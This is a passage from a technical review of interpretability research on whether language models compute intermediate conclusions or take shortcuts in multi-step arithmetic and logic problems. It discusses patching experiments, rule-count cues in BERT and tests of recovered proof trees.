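Patching suggests that the model calculates one variable after another. When the researchers changed the first number, the effects appeared mostly at the end of each equation, in later layers for each successive equation. They then used a control similar to the paired donors described earlier. In the original problem, a = 4 + 6 and d = a + 5, so d is 15. One altered problem has a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10, which gives the same d. Another has a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4, which makes d equal to 9. Beyond the second equation, patches had little effect when d was the same and a clear effect when it differed. The states there therefore carry the value of d rather than the numbers used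 to compute it.

Restricting attention gave further support. Each equation takes six tokens, and when every token could attend only to the latest six, the model could no longer solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the attention window included the previous equation's result.

This is good evidence that the model computes and uses an intermediate conclusion. But the model may be following the order of the text rather than the variable names. Lin and colleagues point out that the variable in each equation always comes from the equation before it, so the model never has to look it up.

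The model trained on shuffled equations solved every two-step problem in random order but only 37% of five-step ones. Its accuracy depended on whether the equations subtracted a variable, as in b = 3 − a. The table gives its accuracy on shuffled problems, where guessing would score about 4%.

| Variables subtracted | 3 steps (%) | 4 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
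| 1 | 73 | 23 | 9 |
| 2 | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | – | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | – | – | 2 |

Lin and colleagues explain this by a shortcut. In the first example, the model can skip a and b and add up the numbers with their signs, which gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second equation is b = 3 − a, this gives the wrong answer, because the 6 and the 2 have to be subtracted although both appear as positive numbers in the prompt. The order of the equations made little difference to accuracy, as this explanation predicts, and the number of subtracted variables hardly affected the model that calculates step by step.

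For patching, the researchers used a larger GPT-2 initialized from pretrained weights, because the first model's accuracy was too low. In three-step problems without a subtracted variable, only the states at the numbers and the output affected the answer. When the second equation subtracted a variable, the state at that variable also affected the answer. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate value only when the problem requires it.

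The claim that such models rely on shortcuts "rather than engaging in true reasoning" is therefore too strong for the larger model. With the equations in order, it solved 97% of five-step problems in which three of the four later equations subtracted a variable, which it could not have done by chaining numbers alone. It solved only 5% when all four subtracted a variable.

The researchers also gave three-step problems to larger models from 2024 and told them to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two. This fits the same shortcut, but the researchers had no access to the models' internal states, so the drop could also mean that these calculations are harder for the models.

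Lin and colleagues did not train a probe for the tree. It would probably do well on both models, since the letters the equations share are enough to reconstruct the gold tree. Comparing the two models would be a good test of whether a probe detects the route a model takes or only the proof.

### Counting rules instead of following them

Evidence that models trained to reason can answer correctly without using the proof goes back to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained BERT on simple logic problems like the five-premise one, with up to 30 statements that could be true or false and proofs of up to six steps. They first set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer performed one step of inference, which proved that BERT could follow the rules correctly. This version solved every problem they gave it with proofs of up to ten steps.

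Training did not lead to that solution. The researchers generated some problems by choosing facts and rules at random and working out the answers, and others by choosing the answers first and then adding rules that fit them. A model trained on the first kind scored 95.5% on new six-step problems of that kind, but 57.3% on six-step problems of the second kind. Since the rules of logic are the same in both, the model cannot have learned to apply them reliably.

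One available cue was the number of rules in the prompt. A prompt with more rules is more likely to contain a chain of them that proves the statement. Among randomly generated problems with 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time. The researchers built a balanced dataset in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. On its six-step problems, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3%.

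Zhang and colleagues write that only the use of this cue can explain the drop. But a model trained on the balanced data also scored lower on it, 94.4% instead of 97.0%, so the balanced problems are probably harder in themselves. The original model's larger drop and the balanced model's better score on the second kind of problem (68.1% against 57.3%) are still evidence that the original model used the number of rules.

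Their evidence is entirely behavioural. It still matters for premise trees, because premise ablation would probably miss this cue. Deleting one rule out of 80 hardly changes the count. Adding many irrelevant rules would be a better test, because the gold tree would stay the same but a model that counts rules should become more likely to answer "true".

### Four kinds of divergence

A recovered tree can match the gold tree and still misdescribe the model in four ways:

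- **Structure readable from the text alone.** The probe works out the tree from information that any network would preserve.
- **An unused by-product.** The model forms the structure, but its answer does not depend on it.
- **A bypassed intermediate.** The answer depends on the right premises, but not through the intermediate conclusion.
- **Parallel routes.** The answer can come through the intermediate conclusion or around it, and either route is enough.

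The untrained-network control described earlier identifies structure that can be read from the text. In a related case, the pause-token model's search pattern comes from training, since plain GPT-2 lacks it, but not from the feedback that was supposed to produce it.

Interventions distinguish the other three. The table extends the earlier comparison of the chain, the surface shortcut and the star by adding parallel routes. The by-product row assumes a model that derives B but answers by the shortcut. The model that bypasses B is the star.

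| What the model does | P1 becomes "A is false" | Insert a false B | P1 becomes "A is false", original B restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the gold chain | false | false | true |
| Forms B as a by-product | true | true | true |
| Bypasses B | false | true | false |
| Has parallel routes | false | true | true |

Changing P1 gives the same answer whether the model bypasses B or uses parallel routes, and so does inserting a false B. Restoring B after changing P1 distinguishes the two cases, because it can recover the original answer only if a route runs through B.

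The published cases fit these rows imperfectly. Depth in the bracket models looks like a by-product when the researchers remove it from the residual stream, but the test on queries and keys suggests that the model uses it to direct attention. Coconut's thoughts on graph problems are a clearer case of bypass, because restoring them recovers none of the output, while restoring the prompt's states recovers most of it. The shuffled equations also show a bypass, though the larger model switches to using the intermediate value when it has to subtract a variable. The fourth agreement model had parallel routes through two layers, as did the tree-climbing transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues on long paths.

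### Tests of every edge

No published study seems to have tested every edge of a recovered proof tree in a pretrained model, though several come close.

Zhong and colleagues recover whole graphs from pretrained models for proofs, arithmetic word problems and programming tasks, but steer all the edges at once. Nguyen and colleagues test individual connections in pretrained models that write out proofs, but these connections join attention heads rather than premises and conclusions. Li and colleagues measure the influence of each latent step on all later ones, but only as total effects, and nobody has established which statement, if any, each step represents.

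Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, block individual edges of a known graph. They trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch to write out arithmetic in Indonesian, following a fixed procedure that works from left to right. The procedure determines which earlier pieces of text each step needs. For a step v, they block its attention to a piece u that it needs, and separately to an earlier piece u′ that it doesn't:

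contrast = (rise in loss at v without u) − (rise in loss at v without u′)

The contrast was already positive early in training, before accuracy rose above 10%. At that stage, the model was taking information from the right places but making mistakes in the small intermediate sums. This is the reverse of the shuffled-equation model, which could give correct answers without following the gold tree.

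But these edges come from the procedure, not from a probe, and the intermediate results appear in the text. A full test would have to find those results in the model's hidden states, and a model that bypasses B may not represent it there.
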